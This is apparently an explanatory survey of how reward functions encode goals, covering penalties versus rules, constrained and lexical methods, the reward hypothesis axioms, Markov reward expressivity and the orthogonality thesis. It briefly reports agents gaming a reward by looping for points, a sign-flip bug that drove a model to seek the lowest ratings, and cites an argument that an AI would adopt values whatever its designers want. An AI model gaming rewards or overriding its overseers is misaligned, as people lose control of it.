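Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained on human feedback can give no real justification for its decisions beyond "it maximized the reward", which they call uninformative. With the reward function above, that justification is circular, since the action earns 1 only because the policy prescribes it. The designer must also know the right action in every state before writing the function, so training on it can only copy a policy the designer already has.

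### Why a finite penalty is not a rule

Designers usually don't want to list the right action for every state, so they penalise violations instead. A penalty of 3 kept the parcel robot on the careful route, worth 4.05, as if it had a rule against breaking vases.

Now suppose that the reward for delivery by the shortcut rises from 8 to 80. The shortcut is then worth 0.7 × 80 − 3 = 53, and the robot breaks the vase. Only a penalty above 51.95 would now prevent this. The original penalty of 3 fails once the delivery reward exceeds about 10.07, since 0.7 × 10.07 − 3 is roughly 4.05, whereas a rule against breaking vases would still apply however large the reward.

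In a small, fully known problem, the designer can make the penalty larger than anything the robot could gain. A large penalty causes problems when the task changes, or when safe behaviour carries a little risk. If the penalty is a million and the careful route has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking a vase, the expected deduction is about 100. A delivery is worth only 4.05, so the robot stays in its dock. An infinite penalty is worse, because every route with any chance of a breakage is then worth minus infinity, and the robot cannot tell a reckless route from a careful one.

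### Whose breakages, and when

The designer also has to decide whose breakages to penalise. Suppose a robot can break one vase to stop another robot from breaking two. If it loses 3 for every broken vase, whoever breaks it, then breaking the vase scores −3 and refusing scores −6, so it breaks the vase. If it loses 3 only for the vases it breaks itself, then breaking the vase scores −3 and refusing scores 0, so it leaves the vase alone. Moral philosophers disagree about whether value can be relative to an agent in this way. Reward can easily be made relative in reinforcement learning, because each agent can have its own reward function.

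A rule against breaking one vase now to avoid breaking two later is harder to write as a reward. Suppose the robot's brakes have failed on a ramp. It can steer into one vase now, which will stop it, or roll on and break two at the next step. The penalty is 3 per vase and counts only the robot's own breakages. Steering into the vase gives a penalty of 3, while rolling on gives a discounted penalty of 6γ. The robot therefore breaks the first vase whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the two penalties are 3 and 5.4.

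A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both losses equally. A lower discount factor protects the first vase only if few enough vases would break later. If three would break at the next step, γ would have to be below one third, and only γ = 0 works for any number. But a robot with γ = 0 would also ignore every parcel it could not deliver at once.

A rule that forbids breaking a vase even to prevent more breakages therefore has to be relative both to the agent and to the time of acting. Schroeder draws the same conclusion about lying. The consequentialized version of a strict rule must treat my lying now as many times worse than other people's lies or my own later ones, and as infinitely worse if the rule is absolute. The return cannot rank outcomes this way, because it adds up the agent's rewards over time with fixed weights. If the robot ignored later breakages when planning,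 it would set out along a route with a vase at the second step and then stop when it reached the vase.

The alternative is to remove the forbidden action from the robot's options at every step. The robot can foresee that the action will be unavailable later and plan accordingly. On the ramp, it is forbidden to steer into the first vase, and at the next step it has no permitted action left, which is the kind of dilemma Brown's definition rules out.

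Not everyone thinks that morality contains rules this strict. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore prefers to treat constraints as ends that an agent must weigh against other ends, rather than as side-constraints, which forbid an act whatever it would achieve. His approach can permit someone to break a promise to help a friend move house if doing so would save a stranger's limb or keep them from breaking five similar promises later. On this view, perhaps the robot should break one vase to avoid breaking two.

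Side-constraints can also include exceptions, and some constraints of this kind match a finite penalty exactly. Portmore considers a rule against taking a chance n of murdering someone unless this saves at least n × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The rule forbids this because she would need to save at least 500. An agent that earned 1 for each life saved and lost 1,000 for each murder would also refuse, since its expected reward from spinning would be 499 − 500 = −1.

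### Budgets, priorities and shields

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations out of the reward function. Each violation has a separate cost c, and the agent looks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Suppose breaking a vase counts as 1 towards a limit of 0.2. The shortcut always breaks the vase at the first step, so the parcel robot may take it at most 20% of the time. Its best policy is to take it exactly that often, for a return of 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.05 = 4.36. If the shortcut's return were ten times as large, the robot's return would rise to 14.44, but it would still break the vase on 20% of trips. To hold breakages steady with a penalty instead, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 1.55 to 51.95. At those exact values the robot is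 indifferent between the routes, so nothing would keep it at 20%.

However, the limit applies to an average, so it doesn't protect the vase's owner on any particular trip. A limit of 0 amounts to a ban, but no policy can satisfy it on the ramp. A constrained process also has the same difficulty as the return in expressing a rule about acting now, because costs add up over time just as rewards do. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 1, the robot on the ramp must break the first vase, since rolling on would cost 1.8.

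Another method is to rank the objectives in strict order, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do with values. Philosophers call this lexical priority. For the parcel robot, avoiding breakages would come first, and delivery rewards would only settle ties. Dreier proposed this kind of weighting for absolute constraints, and Portmore accepts that it gives the same verdicts as a side-constraint, though for a different reason. No delivery reward can then make the robot enter the hall. But if the careful route has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking a vase and staying in the dock has none, the robot never delivers anything. A designer can make it treat very small differences in risk as ties, but that brings back a budget. The ranking also doesn't change what happens on the ramp, where the robot still breaks one vase to avoid two breakages.

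Removing actions from the agent's options comes closest to a rule about what it may do now. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses the example of a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It must not push people into the river, and it should rescue anyone who falls in. Dargasz treats the prohibition as a constraint, which can be enforced by shielding, or blocking forbidden actions. Blocking actions does not make the robot rescue anyone, so it learns rescue as a separate task by reinforcement. Another component infers which duties apply and which takes priority, and learns from corrections by a human or simulated judge. If this component learns that rescue comes first, the robot may push one person off the bridge to save another, so the strictness of the constraint depends on the learned priorities.

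### Policy improvement under a logical rule

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the agent's rules in a formal logic and use the reward function only to describe the task. The rules set minimum probabilities. For example, there must be at least a 0.85 probability that the agent avoids a hazard until it reaches its goal. They admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components.

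Their algorithm starts with a policy that obeys the rule and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it calculates the probability that each action will lead to the required result and discards the actions that fall below the threshold. It then switches to the remaining action with the highest expected return, but only if this raises the policy's return. The number of policies is finite and each change is an improvement, so the algorithm must stop. Makarova and Abbas prove that it stops at a policy that obeys the rule and can't be improved by any permitted change in a single state.

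Such a policy may still be far from the best. In a test with four states, where the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4, the algorithm raised the return from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible. In a grid with six states and a threshold of 0.3, it stopped at 26.03, although an exhaustive search found a permitted policy with a return of 78.71. That policy required different actions in two states. The starting policy already had one of them, but its return was only 14.64 without the other, so the algorithm replaced that action with one that brought an immediate gain.

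Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random, which can free it from such traps. They ran each setting a hundred times in the same grid, with the 0.85 rule about the hazard, and the best setting found the highest possible return, 168.42, in 42 runs. These problems are small enough for a computer to check every policy, and the agent knows all the transition probabilities. The method also considers only policies that never randomise. In the parcel example, a rule that the vase must survive with probability at least 0.8 would then force the robot to take the careful route every time, for a return of 4.05 instead of 4.36.

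The logic that Makarova and Abbas use returns to consequentializing, because it defines an agent's obligations as whatever holds when the agent acts optimally. Obeying the rule therefore means maximising a second, unstated reward function. The algorithm looks for the best task policy among those that maximise this function, so the rule again has lexical priority over the task. Makarova and Abbas never write the function down, and they suspect that for some rules no function that adds up step-by-step rewards would work. A designer could instead assign a value to each whole history, but would need a statement of the rule to decide which histories deserve high values. Makarova and Abbas observe that the values would then seem unnecessary.

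## Which goals a reward function can express

Makarova and Abbas suspected that some rules have no equivalent reward function whose rewards are summed step by step. This conflicts with the reward hypothesis, an assumption behind much of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that we can understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still treats the hypothesis as central to reinforcement learning theory.

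### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is about goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a separate hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it, but they make the stronger claim that one simple reward, in a rich enough environment, would produce perception, memory and social skill without a separate reward for each.

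Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Some goals might have no reward function even if pursuing the remaining goals is enough to produce intelligence. Conversely, agents that maximise a simple reward might never develop language, even if every goal has a reward function. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that agents need several rewards.

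### Four axioms about preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It represents a goal as preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if it produces the preferred lottery at every history length beyond some point.

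Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no view on how the two compare does not.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose an owner prefers a fast delivery to a quiet one, a quiet one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a fast one. No three numbers can rank the deliveries this way, because the number for "fast" would have to be higher than itself.

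Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Both tosses are equally likely to give you chocolate, and when they don't, the first gives you the fruit you prefer.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An absolute rule against breaking vases violates this axiom. Suppose A is delivering two parcels, B is delivering one, and C is breaking a vase. Any gamble with a chance of C, however small, is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

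Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each outcome a number such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a late delivery is as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.6. Only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

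### From utility to reward

A utility function scores whole histories, while a reward function has to score steps. Bowling and colleagues bridge the gap by rewarding each step with the change in utility that it brings. If step t follows history h, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Let the empty history have a utility of 0, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the history after one, two and three steps. The rewards then add up to

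[u(h₁) − 0] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃)

Everything cancels except the utility of the whole history. Any goal that satisfies the four axioms therefore has a reward function, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. Suppose an owner's utility is the square root of the number of parcels delivered. The first parcel earns 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The robot sees the same door and does the same thing each time, so a reward function that depends only on the latest observation and action cannot give the three deliveries different rewards.

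A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action is called a Markov reward. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different lotteries A and B. Each step has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the axiom says that putting t first multiplies the difference between the lotteries by this amount:

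u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

They state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. Suppose t is a minute's wait for a lift, A is a successful delivery, B is a wasted trip, and γ(t) is 1. The owner must then be indifferent between two fair coin flips. In the first, heads gives a wait and then a delivery, and tails gives a wasted trip with no wait. In the second, heads gives a wait and then a wasted trip, and tails gives a delivery with no wait. The chance of a wait is the same in both, and the owner must not care which outcome the wait delays.

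The Markov reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t alone. The axiom becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the ordinary return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Rewards after a step with γ(t) = 0 don't count, as after the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences based on such a return satisfy all five axioms. They have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

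Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used a condition that is easier to grasp, memorylessness, under which what has already happened must not affect which of two continuations is better. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) is also allowed to be greater than 1.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

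A designer can easily reward one fixed policy by giving 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a harder kind of task, in which the designer accepts several policies and rejects the rest. A reward function expresses this task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy has a lower value from the starting state.

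One of their impossibility proofs needs only two states. Suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, whatever it does, and makes a high or low beep in each. Its owner wants to tell from the sound which room it is in. The beeps must therefore differ, but it doesn't matter which room gets which beep.

Let K and H be the expected numbers of visits to the kitchen and the hall, with later visits discounted. The beeps don't affect where the robot goes, so K and H don't depend on the policy. If γ is 0.9 and the robot starts in the kitchen, K is about 5.26 and H about 4.74. The last column below gives the values if the reward is 1 for a high beep in the kitchen or a low beep in the hall, and 0 otherwise.

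| Beep in kitchen, hall | Acceptable | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, low | yes | K·R(kitchen, high) + H·R(hall, low) | 10 |
| low, high | yes | K·R(kitchen, low) + H·R(hall, high) | 0 |
| high, high | no | K·R(kitchen, high) + H·R(hall, high) | 5.26 |
| low, low | no | K·R(kitchen, low) + H·R(hall, low) | 4.74 |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because both totals contain the same four terms. If each acceptable policy were strictly better than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger. So no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor.

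The task violates temporal γ-indifference, under which adding the same first step to two continuations can shrink the difference in their value but cannot reverse which is better. Here, a low beep in the hall is better than a high one if the robot has just made a high beep in the kitchen, and worse if it has just made a low one. The designer can solve the problem by adding the last beep to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next beep is different. The robot can then get the maximum reward by following either acceptable policy.

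Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. They also describe an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function for a task or determines that none exists. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the results don't measure how often the problem arises for goals that people actually have.

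Some of their impossible tasks are less troubling. In one, the sole acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable policy only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because the two policies produce the same histories, so a goal defined over histories provides no basis for preferring either.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply a stricter test, which requires a reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

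They first consider goals that combine several reward functions. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the right ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Suppose a robot can deliver 10 parcels to Ann and none to Ben, 10 to Ben and none to Ann, or 4 to each. An owner who cares most about whoever gets less will prefer the equal plan, but no weighted sum with positive weights ranks that plan first. If Ann's weight is at least as large as Ben's, the plan that favours her scores at least 5 times the sum of the weights, while the equal plan scores only 4 times that sum. If Ben's weight is larger, the same argument applies to the plan that favours him.

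For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot express strict priorities between objectives, or the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum, apart from trivial cases. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that a group and its members all have preferences that fit expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A Markov reward that combines several people's rewards must also be a weighted sum, as in utilitarianism, even if its designer would rather give priority to the worst off.

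Their result on risk is about making an agent cautious by transforming its return. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm or square root of another's return for every sequence. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things rewards can represent, which is consistent with this result because they allow the reward to depend on the history.

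The third class contains what Skalse and Abate call modal goals, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". A modal goal can leave a margin of safety. If a simulation underestimates some danger, a robot that avoids places from which it could quickly get into danger is safer than one that avoids only the danger itself.

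For any particular environment, some ordinary reward function matches a modal goal. But unless the goal only appears to depend on what is possible, no single reward function matches it in every environment. Suppose the pantry door opens from both sides in one house but locks behind the robot in another. Entering the pantry should carry a penalty only in the second house. To write the reward function, the designer would have to work out which rooms are traps in each house, but reinforcement learning is usually meant to let the agent discover how its environment works.

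These theorems do not rule out training an agent to pursue such goals. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle several rewards, risk or some modal goals without first reducing them to a single Markov reward.

### What a memory of the past can fix

A history-dependent reward can express any goal that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, even if the goal violates temporal γ-indifference. The goals involving matching beeps and the square root of the number of parcels violate only temporal γ-indifference, so a history-dependent reward can express both.

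With Ann and Ben, the answer depends on what the owner cares about. If she cares about how many parcels each of them actually gets, the utility of a history can be the smaller of the two numbers, and the robot can earn 1 whenever that number rises. If she cares about how many each can expect, she will prefer a coin toss between the two lopsided plans to either plan, because the coin gives each neighbour an expected 5 parcels. No reward function of any kind can express this preference, because it violates independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally bad plans cannot be better than both.

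Aversion to risk divides in the same way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to temporal γ-indifference and note that a richer state overcomes it. That works in this example because a reward that depends on the first number can make the opposite choice optimal. As a general objective, however, the variance penalty also violates independence, because replacing a certain 0 with an even chance of 0 or something better can lower the score. A certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 has an average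 of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25, below the certain 0.

Limits on averages, as in the constrained Markov decision processes of the previous section, can also violate independence. Suppose the parcel robot may break at most 0.2 vases per trip on average. The shortcut breaks one every time, so the careful route is better. Now suppose that, whichever route is chosen, the robot has a 90% chance of staying in its dock and earning nothing. The shortcut then breaks only 0.1 vases on average, which is within the limit, and returns 0.56 to the careful route's 0.41. The preference has reversed, so remembering past trips cannot turn the limit into a reward. Strict priorities violate continuity, and memory does not help with them either.

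Memory doesn't help with modal goals either. A robot that enters the pantry and stays there has the same history in both houses, even though it could leave the pantry in only one of them.

A history-dependent reward may be hard to learn from, even where one exists. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about a trillion different histories of twenty steps. Abel and colleagues give this rapid growth in the number of histories as a reason to concentrate on Markov rewards. Often the reward can depend on a short summary of the history, such as the last beep or a count of parcels. For a language model, the state already includes all the text so far, so a Markov reward can depend on the whole response. Rewards that depend on history still cannot express goals that violate independence or completeness.

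### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness rules out goals that leave some comparisons open. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that this excludes a serious view in ethics. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice might be impossible to compare, or incommensurable (lacking a common unit of measurement). She points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

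Giving two options the same number treats them as equal, which can be wrong even when neither is better. Suppose one policy scores 6 for happiness and 2 for justice, another scores 2 and 6, and we cannot say which is better. Raising the second policy's justice to 7 clearly improves it, but we may still be unable to say whether it is better than the first. If the original policies had been equal, the improved one would be better than the first.

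How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. If it only has to choose something reasonable, a weighted sum with any positive weights will keep it from choosing a policy that is worse than another in both respects. The sum also ranks options the designer left unranked, but the agent had to choose one anyway. The problem matters more if the designer wants the agent to recognise that a choice is open and leave it to the people affected, because a reward function doesn't distinguish options that are close in value from options that can't be compared.

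Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object to independence, citing a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the usual version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the second. The two choices are identical except for the result of an 89% chance common to both options, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this common part should not affect which option people prefer.

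The conclusion that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives is too broad. An owner who values the square root of the number of parcels is averse to risk but satisfies independence. The axiom excludes caring about an outcome differently because of what else might have happened. For example, someone might choose a certain million over a gamble because they would especially regret ending up with nothing after turning the million down. Bowling and colleagues separate people's goals from their behaviour, so they can treat such choices as mistakes in pursuing a rational goal. That reply is less convincing for people who stand by their choices after seeing that they conflict with the axiom.

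### Biological drives as thresholds

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate two of the axioms. They take an organism's ultimate goal to be persisting and reproducing, and they note that evolution produces many ways of doing this that nobody can rank. Grass, for example, is neither a better nor a worse solution than grasshoppers. They infer that completeness fails. This seems to confuse comparing species with comparing the possible futures of a single organism. A grasshopper could have complete preferences over its own possible futures even if biologists cannot rank species against each other.

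Their argument about particular drives, such as keeping warm or finding food, is stronger. They concede that having many drives is not itself an obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number and the state can include whatever changes their relative importance. The difficulty is the form of a drive, because an animal needs to keep its temperature and acidity within lethal limits rather than maximise them.

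Whether this defeats the reward hypothesis depends on the kind of limit. A reward of 1 for each hour that an animal's temperature stays within safe bounds is an ordinary Markov reward if the state includes temperature. A limit on risk, however, may have no equivalent reward. Suppose a bird can collect 4 units of food safely, or 10 units with a 10% chance of being caught, and it aims to collect as much as it can while keeping that risk at or below 5%. It should take the risky option half the time, for an average of 7 units. No scalar reward makes this mixture better than both pure options, because its expected reward is always halfway between theirs. Hamidi and Deacon are right that such a goal has no reward function, but whether animals have fixed limits on risk or trade food against danger is a separate question.

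### Reward as notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. On this view, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Rules for combining rewards over time and over uncertain outcomes turn them into values, and values have meaning only because they rank policies. Two different reward functions therefore mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

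Adding bonuses for progress to a reward function can change which policies are best, depending on how the bonuses are defined. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds a smaller goal of running faster than the day before. If she rewards herself for every improvement but ignores setbacks, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days forever. If she instead adds a point for each minute faster and subtracts one for each minute slower, the total depends only on her first and last times, and alternating gains her nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the general form of such bonuses in 1999. Each bonus is the discounted value of some function at the next state minus its value at the current state, and adding bonuses of this form leaves the best policies unchanged.

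Abel and Ho treat the reward hypothesis as a claim about how much one notation, the Markov reward, can express. Average reward, limits on costs and strict priorities are other notations that can express goals a Markov reward cannot. A designer may still accept the less expressive Markov reward, partly because it works well with dynamic programming, which makes computation easier.

Equating the meaning of a reward with a ranking of policies leaves out why one policy ranks above another. Consequentializing has the same limitation. Two designers might rank every policy for the parcel robot identically, one because broken vases upset their owner and the other because vases are expensive to replace. On Abel and Ho's account, their reward functions mean the same thing. The difference would appear only when they wrote rewards for a new situation, such as a house full of cheap vases that the owner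 loved.

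## Whether intelligence constrains goals (the orthogonality thesis)

The limits on what a reward function can express do not depend on how intelligent the agent is. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does little to limit an agent's goals either. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily recognise a goal as pointless or cruel and give it up, though many people expect it to.

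"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, similarly define it as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence may reject the thesis only because they use the word differently. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* uses "efficiency" instead, because "intelligence" has too many connotations. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats wisdom, which governs what a system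 optimises, as a separate property from intelligence.

### Four readings

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, but people also use it to support stronger conclusions, each of which requires a different interpretation of the thesis.

| Reading | Claim | Conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | For nearly any goal, a highly intelligent agent could have that goal in some environment | Intelligence alone does not guarantee good behaviour |
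| Every environment | It could have that goal in any environment | An agent will keep its goal wherever it finds itself |
| Equal ease | Designers could build it as easily for one goal as for another | Developers can make a system intelligent first and choose its goal later |
| No correlation | Among the systems people will in fact build, intelligence and goals are unrelated | More capable systems will be no likelier to have good goals |

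*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) calls the possibility reading weak orthogonality and the every-environment reading strong orthogonality. Bostrom defends the possibility reading. He says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we like. He also thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values, which contradicts the reading that all goals are equally easy to build in.

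*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The accusation is fair when someone argues that advanced AI will probably be hostile because most possible goals are bad for us. Developers don't pick goals at random, so a bad goal isn't probable just because most possible goals are bad.

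### The reward function as a free input

Reinforcement learning provides a direct argument that the same level of intelligence can be combined with different goals. The reward function and the transition probabilities are separate inputs to the Bellman equation, so a designer can replace the reward function, leave everything else alone, and run the same algorithm to find the best policy for the new reward function.

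Suppose the parcel robot can also stay in its dock, or enter the hall, break the vase and turn back. The table shows the return of each plan under the owner's true reward R, which subtracts 3 for breaking the vase, and under its negation, −R.

| Plan | Return under R | Return under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 4.05 | −4.05 |
| Shortcut | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase and turn back | −3 | 3 |

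A robot that maximises R delivers the parcel by the careful route, while one that maximises −R breaks the vase and goes home. Both use the same map of the house, the same estimate of how often the side door is open, and the same calculation, so having the better goal does not make the first robot any better at planning.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung extends this argument to trained systems. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, and that even a large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as simple as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collects points, which takes skill but achieves nothing the designers wanted. Dung assumes that the reward function determines the trained system's final goal, which may not be true.

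An accident in 2019 reversed the goal of a language model. Ziegler and colleagues were training the model on human ratings, and they describe the accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The model was supposed to maximise

r − β · KL

Here r is the reward model's score, and β · KL is the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so that the model in effect maximised

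−r − β · KL

The model kept writing fluent English while seeking the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The model kept its command of English when its objective was reversed, as we would expect under the possibility reading. But it had learned English earlier, by predicting text, and the penalty for drifting from the original model preserved that ability. Ziegler and colleagues did not show that a model could learn English from the reversed reward alone.

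Developers can choose any reward function, but that doesn't show which goals are likely either. Every reward function has a negation, but developers rarely train on it, and this team did so only by mistake. To estimate how often advanced systems will have bad goals, we would need to know how developers choose rewards, how often they get them wrong, and what systems learn from those rewards.

### Where the argument fails

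Some goals are too complicated for some agents. For example, a reward function might assign an unrelated number to every possible history, and an agent without enough memory to store those numbers could not pursue that goal. Bostrom allows for this. He adds that a goal may have to be integrated with an agent's decision-making before we can say that the agent has it, and that this integration may take some intelligence.

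Goals about the agent itself can also conflict with intelligence. An intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself will probably not stay intelligent for long.

The need to learn from rewards also limits which reward functions will work. Dung notes that rewards must not be too sparse. If a robot chooses among four actions at each step and earns a reward only for one exact sequence of twenty, it will find that sequence by random trial about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. A robot that earns the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn. Dung leaves open whether many different reward functions could teach a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, general intelligence would indirectly limit the goals of systems trained with rewards. A designer could still try to give a goal to a system that had learned its skills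 by other means.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Believing that a bridge is unsafe keeps you off it only if you want to avoid falling. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any moral facts, without acquiring a new final goal.

Bostrom draws on Hume but thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate action. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming them, or be so unlike us that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

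Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

Dung defends the thesis against the objection that moral thinking is part of intelligence. Peter Railton has suggested that responsiveness to evidence and responsiveness to moral considerations may depend on each other as they develop, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, a superintelligent machine might also be better than us at ethics. Dung replies that the thesis is about goals, whereas skill in moral reasoning is an ability. A paperclip maximiser might write excellent ethics papers and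 still have no motive to act on them.

But people do seem to reconsider their final goals, so a machine might too. One of Dung's answers is that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is hard to believe, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of other goals. His better answer is that training may fix an AI system's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of us.

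### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective moral values whether or not its designers want it to.

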